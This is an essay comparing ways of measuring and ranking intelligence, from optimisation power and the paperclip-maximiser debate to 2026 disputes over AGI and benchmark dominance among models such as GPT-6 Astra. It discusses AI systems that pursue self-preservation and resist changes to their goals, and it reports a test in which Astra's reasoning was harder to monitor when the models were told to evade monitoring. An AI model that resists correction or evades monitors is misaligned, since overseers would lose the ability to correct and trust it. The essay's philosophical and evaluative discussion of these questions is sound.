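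Suppose a burglar faces a safe with 1,024 combinations, only one of which opens it. If he opens it, he has reached the top 1/1,024 of his ranking and scores 10 bits. A woman who wants to park near the theatre and gets the best of 16 free spaces has reached the top 1/16 of hers and scores 4 bits. The burglar scores higher, even though the two want different things. Each bit also makes luck a less likely explanation, since a random turn of the dial would open the safe only once in 1,024 tries. But a single result can still mislead, because someone who buys one ticket in a million-ticket raffle and wins scores about 20 bits by luck.

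The measure works well when the set of outcomes is clear and every outcome is about as easy to reach as any other, but neither condition is common. A child who sets ten light switches to the pattern she wants scores 10 bits, because there are 1,024 possible patterns. A grandmaster who wins a hard game of chess scores log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, if the possible outcomes are a win, a draw and a loss. Counting the final positions of the pieces instead would change the grandmaster's score, but the definition doesn't require it. The score depends on what fraction of the possible outcomes would have satisfied the agent, which only sometimes indicates how hard it was to reach one of them.

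How we divide up the outcomes can matter as much as the choice of reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's measure. Suppose a boy puts three toys away in a box. If we only record whether each toy is in the box, there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible outcomes and he scores 3 bits. If we also record which of seven places on the floor a toy could be in, there are 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 outcomes and the same tidying scores 9 bits.

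An easily pleased agent also has a low maximum score, however clever it is. If it likes half of the possible outcomes equally well and dislikes the rest, it can never score more than 1 bit. So the measure can be applied to agents with different purposes, but some purposes allow higher scores than others.

### The stone's preferences

A stone falls from a cliff onto a beach, which we divide into 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) small squares. If we suppose that the stone wanted to land in exactly the square where it did, then it got its first choice of all these outcomes and scores 20 bits, twice as many as the burglar.

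Nobody would accept this, because we chose the stone's preferences after seeing where it fell. Choosing preferences this way can make any behaviour look successful, much as Leike and Hutter could make almost any agent look intelligent by choosing the weights to suit it. So the preference ranking has to be based on something other than the result. Before the burglar touched the dial, we had reason to believe he wanted the safe open, because he had brought a bag and asked the night watchman about the lock.

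We can also change things and see what happens. The stone stays put after we carry it three metres along the beach, whereas the burglar tries another combination if his first one fails. The boulder and the route-planning program differed in the same way.

A marble in a bowl is a harder case. We can specify the bottom as its goal in advance, and when we push it up the side it rolls back. If the bottom is one of 1,024 places in the bowl, the marble scores 10 bits every time. But if the only way to a lower place is over a small ridge, the marble stays where it is. Yudkowsky distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, which he defined as optimisation that works efficiently across many different domains. The marble succeeds in only one domain, and only when the path is downhill all the way, so it isn't intelligent by this definition. But the definition again requires a range of domains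 and some way of weighting them, which also caused problems for Legg and Hutter.

### Comparing utility between persons

Economists have a similar problem with utility, the number they use to describe how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 describe her choices, but so do 1,000, 500 and 0. If Bob's utility for tea is given as 10, we can't conclude from Ann's 1,000 that she enjoys tea more than he does. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation of people's behaviour could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

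Optimisation power avoids part of this difficulty because it uses only the order of Ann's preferences and the number of outcomes, so multiplying all her utilities by a hundred doesn't change her score. If she and Bob each get their first choice of three drinks, they each score 1.6 bits, even if she is desperate for tea and he hardly cares what he drinks. These scores would be a bad basis for deciding who should get the last cup, but we can use them to compare Ann and Bob's success without comparing their satisfaction, as with the two chess players.

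Equally rare outcomes may not be equal achievements. The parking space and the safe have different numbers, but these come from two different lists, and to compare them we had to assume that a bit on one list is worth a bit on the other. The example of the child with the light switches shows that it often isn't. To correct for this, we would have to consider how well other agents do at the same task, or how much knowledge and planning it requires, and then we would no longer be comparing agents only by their own preferences.

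### What a smuggler and a coastguard both need

Knowledge and planning may be a better basis for comparison than either formula. A smuggler and a coastguard officer want opposite things, but both need to know the tides, read a chart and work out how far a boat can go on a tank of fuel. So the question of which is the better navigator matters to both.

Building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue many of the same things as means. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström lists staying in existence, improving oneself and acquiring resources as such means. An agent that wants to cure malaria and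 one that wants to count every grain of sand in the Sahara would both benefit from better computers and from not being switched off before they finish.

This answers part of the defence of step 3, that only the life a creature actually leads can settle which abilities count. If many different lives call for the same abilities, then those abilities will often have similar weights under different creatures' purposes. If the smuggler dominates the officer on tides, charts and fuel gauges, he is the better navigator by her purposes as well as his.

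Different goals only partly overlap in what they require. A hermit who wants only to sit quietly has little use for more resources, and a program whose final goal was to be switched off would have no use for staying on. Even agents that need the same kind of thing may need very different amounts of it. A bat and an accountant can both use a good memory for places, but the accountant can get by with a much worse one. Shared needs therefore give us some useful standards of comparison, but no way to combine them into one score.

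The philosopher David Chalmers argued in a 2010 paper on the singularity that a single score for intelligence may not be necessary. The singularity is the idea that machines will design cleverer machines, which will design still cleverer ones, until they are far cleverer than people. Chalmers wrote that the argument needs only one specific ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as skill at designing AI systems, so it can work even if "cleverer" has no clear meaning over such a range. If people can build a machine that is better at this than they are, that machine can build a better one, and so on, unless something gets in the way. Other abilities we care about, such as skill at medical research, will also rise if they are correlated with this one.

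Chalmers's reply shows how much people can argue about without settling whether machines are smarter overall. Even if step 3 is true and neither people nor machines will ever be smarter overall, a machine could still become better than every person at designing machines, and better at many other things as a result. Anyone who was worried about that, or looking forward to it, would have no reason to stop. The reply doesn't show that the singularity will happen, since each new improvement may be harder than the last.

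### Can a paperclip maximiser think better of it?

Both formulas take the agent's goal as given, so neither directly measures how well the agent chooses what to aim for. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) consider this an important omission. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at pursuing whatever goal one has, from general intelligence, which covers all human mental abilities, including the ability to reflect on goals. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the instrumental kind.

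Müller and Cannon use the distinction to criticise a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. They say that "intelligent" means generally intelligent in the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, but has to mean instrumentally intelligent in the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The argument's usual example is an AI that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine far better than people at everything would also be better at ethics, and so would presumably see that this was a terrible idea.

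Häggström answers that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that wouldn't serve some goal. He accepts that the paperclip machine might sometimes reflect on its goal. But it would judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by the number of paperclips, the only standard it has. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would usually refuse.

The machine would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the machine and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, the captor will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The machine changes its goal to secure those paperclips.

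Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. They find it arbitrary that supporters of the argument for AI risk suppose it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but never that it might realise that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström replies that the machine can consider that thought, but if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the thought may be false, and superior intelligence would help the machine reject it. He admits that this depends on what words like "bad" mean. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals, a very intelligent machine might discover them and change its goal. He leaves that question open, though he thinks the argument for AI risk survives.

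Häggström is convincing about the paperclip machine because he has described an agent with one fixed goal that settles everything. He is less convincing about intelligence in general, because an ability can serve many goals and still be more than skill at serving them. A solicitor deciding whether to leave the law and open a bakery doesn't ask which choice would lead to more legal work. She may not know what she wants most, and working that out seems to be a large part of thinking well about the decision. Häggström suggests that this sort of flexibility may be a symptom of human confusion, and that it is debatable whether people have final goals at all.

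If people don't have final goals, Yudkowsky's measure has trouble even with them, because it needs a settled order of preference. Suppose the solicitor opens the bakery and is happy there. She has done badly by the ranking she had at twenty, when she wanted to be a judge, but very well by the one she has at fifty. To choose between these rankings, we would have to decide whether changing her mind was a mistake. Now suppose her husband spent the same years wavering between dentistry and the navy without looking into either. Whatever we decide about her change of mind, we can say that she was better than he was at choosing what to do, though they never wanted the same things.

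## The dispute over whether AI already has general intelligence

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI systems already have general intelligence, even though people still set the systems' goals. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we now have generally intelligent machines. Most of the philosophers who commented on the post were unconvinced.

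### The Oracle of Delphi

Eddy Chen's group start from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They explain it in terms of breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They rely on clear examples rather than an exact threshold: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it multiplies.

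Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, reports that the group think a system can be generally intelligent even if it makes mistakes, cannot do some tasks, thinks differently from people, and falls short of superhuman ability. Chen points out that no individual person knows everything either.

Their evidence comes in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time, more often than the real people did. The second tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several subjects, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. The group claimed only the first two tiers for the models of early 2026 and considered that enough,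 because we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

We ask for broader evidence of general intelligence from machines than from people, with some justification. A teenager who wins a medal in mathematics can almost certainly also give directions to the bus stop and notice that a friend is upset. Human abilities tend to come together, so we can infer a lot about the rest from one good result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests, whose scores at best correlate with other abilities only in humans. A machine's medal is weaker evidence of its other abilities, so it is reasonable to check those separately.

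Eddy Chen's group argue in the commentary that "intelligence does not require autonomy", so a system need not have purposes of its own to count as intelligent. They acknowledge that the language models of the time did not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually acted only when a user gave them a task. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately when asked a question. Their comparison of people and machines requires only that both attempt the same tasks.

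Will Conner, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this is much too hasty. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. But forming a new goal doesn't always require a purpose of one's own. Suppose a woman asks a travel program to get her to Lyon by noon. The airline cancels her flight, so the program looks for a train. Getting her onto a train is a new goal in a situation nobody planned for, but it serves her purpose of reaching Lyon rather than one of the program's own.

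Conner's point is stronger against an oracle, a system that only answers questions. If a house smells of gas, a sensible guest will mention it, but an oracle won't help unless someone asks. Noticing what needs doing is part of practical reasoning, which is on the group's own list. An oracle therefore lacks one important ability, but we can still compare its answers with a person's.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus count autonomous goal-directed behaviour among the original standards for artificial general intelligence (AGI), citing Legg and Hutter's definition. But the agents in that definition pursue whatever reward somebody else has set, so it doesn't require an agent to choose its own goals.

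Their criticism of benchmarks is better. Developers can train a model on the benchmark or on very similar material, and the model may then do worse on slightly different problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable various news sources were. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to remain confident. Counting only matching verdicts would not have revealed this difference. Other parts of their case are weaker now. The occupational studies they cite date from 2023, and their complaint that models struggle with long tasks is hard to reconcile with even the lowest of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, though that estimate was uncertain.

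### Fool's gold and wax apples

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) finds three faults in the group's definition. First, he says it is circular, because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence. The list of domains largely answers this objection, since we can check whether a system proves theorems without deciding whether proving theorems is cognitive.

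His second objection is that the definition is too broad. A definition based on performance can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to rule out pyrite. Third, Feser thinks the definition treats the effects of intelligence as its essence. Water is clear, but it is water because it is H<sub>2</sub>O. In his view, the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and skill at mathematics and science follows from that ability.

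The hard question is whether a performance could ever show more than imitation. Goldsmiths could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone knew about atoms, by weighing it, scratching it and putting acid on it. Like tests of an AI's performance, these showed only how the metal behaved, but they covered more than its colour. The miner's mistake was to stop at one test, and Eddy Chen's group at least propose a series of them.

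Feser denies that any series would be enough, and an example from the philosopher Tim Maudlin on Daily Nous seems to support him. A table that listed a suitable reply to everything a person could type would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Covering just the 100-character messages made from 26 letters and a space would take 27<sup>100</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence.

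He is right about that. But he adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being so enormous, which assumes that language models are unintelligent. A language model is far too small to store a reply to every possible message, so it must work out most of its replies in some way. We can't tell from the table whether that way is intelligent.

Maudlin also compares us to a shopper who can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but who would need to look more closely if she knew that many people were making convincing copies. This is a good reason to examine a machine more carefully than a person, though the examination might still show that the machine's intelligence is real.

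Feser argues that computers can only simulate understanding, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. He compares them to a stage magician, whose tricks we know aren't magic, however impressive they are, because he uses sleight of hand. But a neuron also responds to voltages and chemicals rather than to the meanings of words. If that rules out understanding in a machine, it seems to rule it out in a brain too. Feser's longer defence is in a book called *Immortal Souls*, so he may well answer that a person thinks with more than neurons. But then his argument depends on a controversial view of the mind, and is no longer the "simple and straightforward conceptual point" he takes it to be.

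Even if Feser is right, his argument doesn't help someone who thinks that people and machines can't be ranked. His standard is based on concepts and reasoning, not purposes, and it ranks every normal adult above every computer. It also leaves most practical questions open. As one of Feser's readers pointed out, computers that made revolutionary discoveries without help would have massive consequences whether or not they were "really" intelligent. People would still want to compare their discoveries with those of human scientists, even if they had to use another word for the comparison.

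### One doctor or the whole profession

Another objection is that comparing AI with an individual tested at a desk may leave out most of human intelligence, because people have bodies, learn from one another and work in groups. *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, contains several versions of this objection.

Eddy Chen's group reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner objects on Daily Nous that Hawking had a body and directed his own life. Hawking had also grown up walking and playing like other children, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without a body. Another commenter, Daniel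 Story, points out that if general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and controlling a body is one of them, the alien on the radio may not have it. The group can exclude physical skills, but then they are choosing which human abilities matter.

If having no body limits a model's intelligence, the limit should appear in what the model can do. One reader of Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models drew a good possum, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. The reader blamed the models' lack of experience of the physical world. Another reader blamed the way developers had added image software to the models, and expected them to fix the problem within one to three years. On either explanation, people could do something that those models couldn't, and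 the test was fair to both people and models.

A comparison can also reveal a social limit. The legal philosopher's blog also reports that law professors found language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested reason is that models learn from written judgments, which leave out many considerations that influence judges.

One reader of Leiter Reports complains that the commentary excuses a model for not matching number theorists at number theory, on the grounds that no single person masters every subject, even though the model has data, memory and energy that no single person has. He suggests comparing a machine with a human who needs the same energy and space. Otherwise, he says, we are like people who fire a projectile from a huge cannon, compare its path with a bird's, and announce that they have achieved flight. Lawrence might agree, since his definition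 counts energy, but Legg and Hutter would ignore energy use.

Both comparisons are legitimate, and there are others. We could compare a medical model with a doctor working alone, with a doctor who has a library and colleagues, or with the whole profession. A model could easily do better than the lone doctor and worse than the profession. Eddy Chen's group are concerned only with individuals. Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". So even if their conclusion is true, we learn little from it about how machines compare with humanity as a whole. It can still be reasonable to test individuals, as schools do, even though pupils learn most of what they know from other people.

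A reader of Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when we ask of a language model, "Is it intelligent?" We could mean one version of the software, one conversation, or all the computing together. An evaluator has to decide which of these to assess, just as a hospital has to decide whether to assess a surgeon or a surgical team.

### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Eddy Chen's group assume that people have general intelligence. They mention the view that nobody does, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran singles out this step on Daily Nous. The view was not very remote, since one of the best-known researchers in the field had publicly defended it two months earlier.

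Yann LeCun is a winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that people only think their intelligence is general and that "it's simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they can't remember and search enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

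Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as doing well across all computable environments. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean being able in principle to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large models behind today's AI both approximate this, though he accepts that any real, finite system must specialise to some extent. He finds it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

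LeCun replied at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and others (2026). They argue that people are neither universal nor general, because with limited time, memory and attention they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we don't notice this because we can't see our own blind spots. They deny that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, is "objectively good at chess", since a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write.

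This is an odd use of "objectively". Carlsen can be good at chess for a human and still play worse than the best programs. The example also counts against the idea that a comparison requires a shared purpose. Human brains evolved to keep people alive and chess programs did not, but Goldfeder and colleagues easily say which plays better. If human intelligence is specialised, ranking minds overall becomes harder, but comparing them at particular tasks remains easy.

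Hassabis's view depends even less on a shared purpose, because a system that could learn anything could adopt anyone's goal. But if two systems both have his kind of generality, we can't use it to tell which is smarter. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop could run any program a modern data centre can, but nobody thinks the two are equally impressive. Easwaran makes a similar point about Alan Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine but is generally slower, and may for that reason be much less intelligent. To rank Hassabis's general systems, we have to compare how much they can learn in a limited time, so the limits that LeCun emphasises matter.

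The two men therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Both think people can learn a great deal, and both think finite systems have to specialise. Hassabis also didn't believe that AI had reached human level, and in January he called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). Expectations have changed quickly. The Decoder later reported that his colleague Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs.

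### Proteins, laundry and the cello

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of AGI with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that are beyond humans. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

They expect specialised systems to do best because resources are limited. A system that folds both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than one that does nothing else. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, but these don't show much about problems with structure. The argument from limited resources is better, though they concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. Someone who knows Latin, for example, will learn Italian faster. Proteins and laundry may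 have little in common, but for other pairs of tasks we would have to test whether learning them together helps.

Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with the *Nature* commentary about learning speed. In the commentary, Eddy Chen's group dismiss the complaint that language models need far more examples than children do. They consider a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level just as good a player as one who took a single year. Goldfeder and colleagues think that difference in learning time is exactly what we should measure.

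Two violinists may play equally well today even though one has studied for ten years and the other for one. An orchestra that needs a violinist tonight can hire either, but if it needs someone to take up the cello by next season, it should probably ask the one who has studied for a year. In the dispute over AI, the commentary is right about present ability, and LeCun's group is right about the ability to learn. Which violinist is more talented overall depends on which of these we mean, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to weigh them against each other.

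Learning speed is also harder to measure than it seems. A program that studies ten million games overnight has learned very quickly if we count the hours, but very slowly if we count the games. A fair test must also account for earlier learning, since a viola player will pick up the violin faster than an equally talented trumpeter.

Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", because testing it would require an endless list of tasks. But their own measure also requires somebody to choose the new tasks. They limit these to tasks with "utility", admit that they haven't defined it, and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument. That choice could still affect which of two systems counts as more adaptable, because one may learn languages faster and the other may learn to use tools faster. So their definition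 does depend on a purpose, but it is the purpose of the people who decide what is useful, and the system doesn't have to share it.

### A person and an ant

In *Turing cycles* (2026), a blogger who disagrees with parts of the *Nature* commentary says the bigger problem is the question the commentary asks. One reason to agree comes from Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who doubt that general intelligence is a single capacity that a system either has or lacks. Recognising shapes in a cluttered room, solving verbal puzzles and grasping a cup all require intelligence, but may have little else in common. So they treat general intelligence as varying by degree along many dimensions, which no single score can capture.

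Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of people. Intelligence is strange in this sense if its behaviour or inner workings don't resemble ours. An image classifier may recognise objects reliably but make a mistake as silly as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle after the picture is changed in a way no person can see. On a single scale of intelligence, that mistake might place the classifier far below people, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they are stupid. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution that a high IQ score doesn't show that a language model has the broad abilities we would expect in a person with the same score.

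They hope this will help us resist asking which kind of being "is actually smarter and by how much". But as with Chang's oatmeal and cereal, we can often say which is smarter without saying by how much. Lacking an exact scale makes only the close cases hard. No single number measures health, for example, and we may not be able to say whether a woman with diabetes is healthier than a man with a bad heart, but we can say that a marathon runner with a cold is healthier than a patient in a coma.

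A person and a desert ant are a good test because each can do something the other can't. Most people couldn't match the ant's walk home without instruments, so the person doesn't dominate the ant. But people can learn languages, mend roofs, store food for a coming winter, and carry a compass to make up for their poor sense of direction. To rank the ant higher overall, an evaluator would have to weigh its few specialities more heavily than all these abilities combined.

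Someone could favor the ant by counting walking home at noon, at dusk and from the north as separate abilities, while treating everything people do with language as one. That would be a rival scoring model of the kind Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind, but much less plausible than the usual ones. An ant that can get home from the north can presumably get home from the south, but a person who drafts excellent contracts may be hopeless at comforting a child. Dividing the ant's walks into a hundred kinds therefore doesn't widen its range of abilities. Scoring the whole colony wouldn't help either, because the fair comparison would then be with a village of people.

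The list of tasks may favor people because people wrote it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we can't detect electric fields in water or hover while dodging a ball. Those abilities would matter in a comparison with an electric fish or a hummingbird, and for the same reason a comparison with an ant should include its sense of smell. The person still has a far wider range of abilities than the ant. An evaluator who cares only about getting home across the sand will prefer the ant, but that compares them at only one task.

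So we can say that people are smarter than ants overall, even though their purposes are very different and nobody can quantify the gap. Comparing a person with the AI systems of early 2026 was much harder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that these systems could absorb huge amounts of text but had trouble with everyday visual scenes and delicate manual work. Each side had many important advantages, so reasonable evaluators could disagree about which was smarter overall. Step 3 may well have been true of that pair, but the reason would be their mixed strengths rather than their different purposes.

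Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. They may be right, but ants have kept some advantages over people, and people are still smarter than ants. A machine could therefore become smarter overall than any person while remaining strange and worse than people at some things. For that to happen, the things people still did better would have to matter as little, among all abilities, as an ant's ability to find its way home across bare sand.

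## GPT-6 Astra's results and what a lead on every listed task would show

To rank a person above an ant, we had to judge how much the ant's one speciality matters. If one system dominated another, we could rank them without that judgement. OpenAI's results for its model GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, come close to dominance in some comparisons. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the company thinks Astra probably marks the start of artificial general intelligence.

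### When weights stop mattering

Suppose system A scores 90 at writing code and 40 at summarising contracts, while system B scores 60 and 70. If coding has a weight of 0.7 and contracts 0.3, A gets 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75 and B gets 63. Swapping the weights puts B ahead, 67 to 55. A wins whenever coding has more than half the weight, so a software firm and a law firm might reasonably choose different systems.

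Now suppose A's score for contracts rises to 75. A then dominates B, leading by 30 points in one task and 5 in the other, so it wins under any positive weights.

Suppose A scores a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub> on the listed tasks and B scores b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>n</sub>, with higher scores better. A dominates B if a<sub>i</sub> ≥ b<sub>i</sub> for every task and a<sub>i</sub> > b<sub>i</sub> for at least one. If A dominates B, then A ranks higher under any formula for an overall score that rises whenever one task score rises and the rest stay the same.

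We can prove this by replacing B's scores with A's, one task at a time. Each replacement leaves the overall score unchanged if the two scores are equal and raises it if A's is higher. A's score is higher on at least one task, so after the last replacement the overall score, which is now A's, is higher than B's.

The proof uses only which system did better on each task. One task could be scored in minutes and another in percentages, with no way to convert between them, and the result would still hold. So two systems can be incommensurable in Chang's sense and still have a clear ranking. But every improvement on a task has to raise the formula's result. An examiner who counted only how many scores were above 50 would call A and B equal, since both score above 50 on both tasks.

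Dominance is also the only case in which the same system comes out ahead under every set of positive weights. If A and B each lead on at least one task, either can be made to come out ahead by putting nearly all the weight on a task where it leads.

If we add a third task, reading blurred photographs, on which A scores 10 and B scores 80, A no longer dominates. With equal weights, B now averages 70 and A about 58. Leaving the photographs off the list had the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. Dominance therefore settles the dispute over weights only for the tasks on the list. Someone who thinks a creature's own life determines which abilities count can make the same argument about which tasks to include.

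### Astra, Sol and Fable 5.1

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a table of results for Astra and five other models. Astra does better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all 38 rows where both have scores. Some leads are tiny, such as 60.3% to 59.9% on LifeSciBench, a biology test. Others are large, such as 63.9% to 42.7% on moving databases from one system to another.

If the two models were equally good and the tests were independent, Astra would win all 38 by luck about once in 275 billion tries. The tests overlap and several are OpenAI's own, but luck is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern, even if it could easily explain any one of the tiny leads. If Astra really were better at all 38 tasks and each test had a 95% chance of showing it, Astra would still win all 38 only about one time in seven. A single narrow loss is therefore weak evidence against one system being better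 than another at every task on a list.

Astra leads Sol on every task on this list, but it might not on a list drawn up by a buyer. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that both scored 61 on its general intelligence index, which combines several tests. Astra used fewer tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, but each token cost two and a half times as much as Sol's, so Astra cost more overall. A buyer who considers cost as well as the index score therefore has a reason to prefer Sol.

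OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in a test where the models were told to evade monitoring. A safety team would count this against Astra. But OpenAI attributes it partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes, which another evaluator might count as an ability. The two evaluators would disagree about which model did better, and dominance can't resolve this because it applies only when everyone agrees which scores are better.

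Astra's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was less complete, covering 15 of the 17 rows with scores for both models. Astra trails by 61.2 to 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis index and by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions that models in this comparison could use tools to answer. OpenAI left Fable 5.1's score blank for Artificial Analysis's separate coding index, but Artificial Analysis reports that Astra trails there too, 67 to 70.

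OpenAI's table also gives each model's best score across effort settings, which control roughly how much a model reasons before it answers. Different rows may come from different settings, so a customer who uses only one setting may not find Astra ahead on every task where the table shows it leading.

### Two scores on the same games

Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

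ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, designed the Standard harness to treat every company's models alike. With it, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose.

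The harness made more difference than the effort setting did. The technology site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's table makes the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% under Sol's conditions, which reduces its lead from 92 points to 55.

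Changing the harness reversed the order of another pair of models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that retained its reasoning and condensed old material, and got 38.3%. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these, as long as testers clearly report them and the cost, but he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark.

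Both harnesses are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what an OpenAI customer can use. Because they measure different things, it is safest to treat them as two separate tasks in a test of dominance.

### The models of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* compares it with other leading models on ten benchmarks. Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, on all ten, and GPT-6 Astra on all nine for which Astra has a score. Those nine include Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra had also lost to Fable 5.1.

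Claude Fable 5.2's winning cybersecurity score comes from Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and often refuses cybersecurity work, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the performance shown in the table.

Fable 5.2 no longer leads on every task when the list is longer. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, covers results that Anthropic reported but left out of its main chart. Opus 5.5 does better than Fable 5.2 on ProgramBench and slightly better on DRACO, and GPT-6 Astra does better on a legal benchmark. The order of Fable 5.2 and Astra on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on which of two harnesses is used.

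| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| RoboDojo, a simulated two-armed robot | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8% | – |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| ProgramBench | 85.6% | 91.2% | – | – |
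| Legal Agent Benchmark | 7.2% | – | 8.6% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 79% | – | 62.7% | – |
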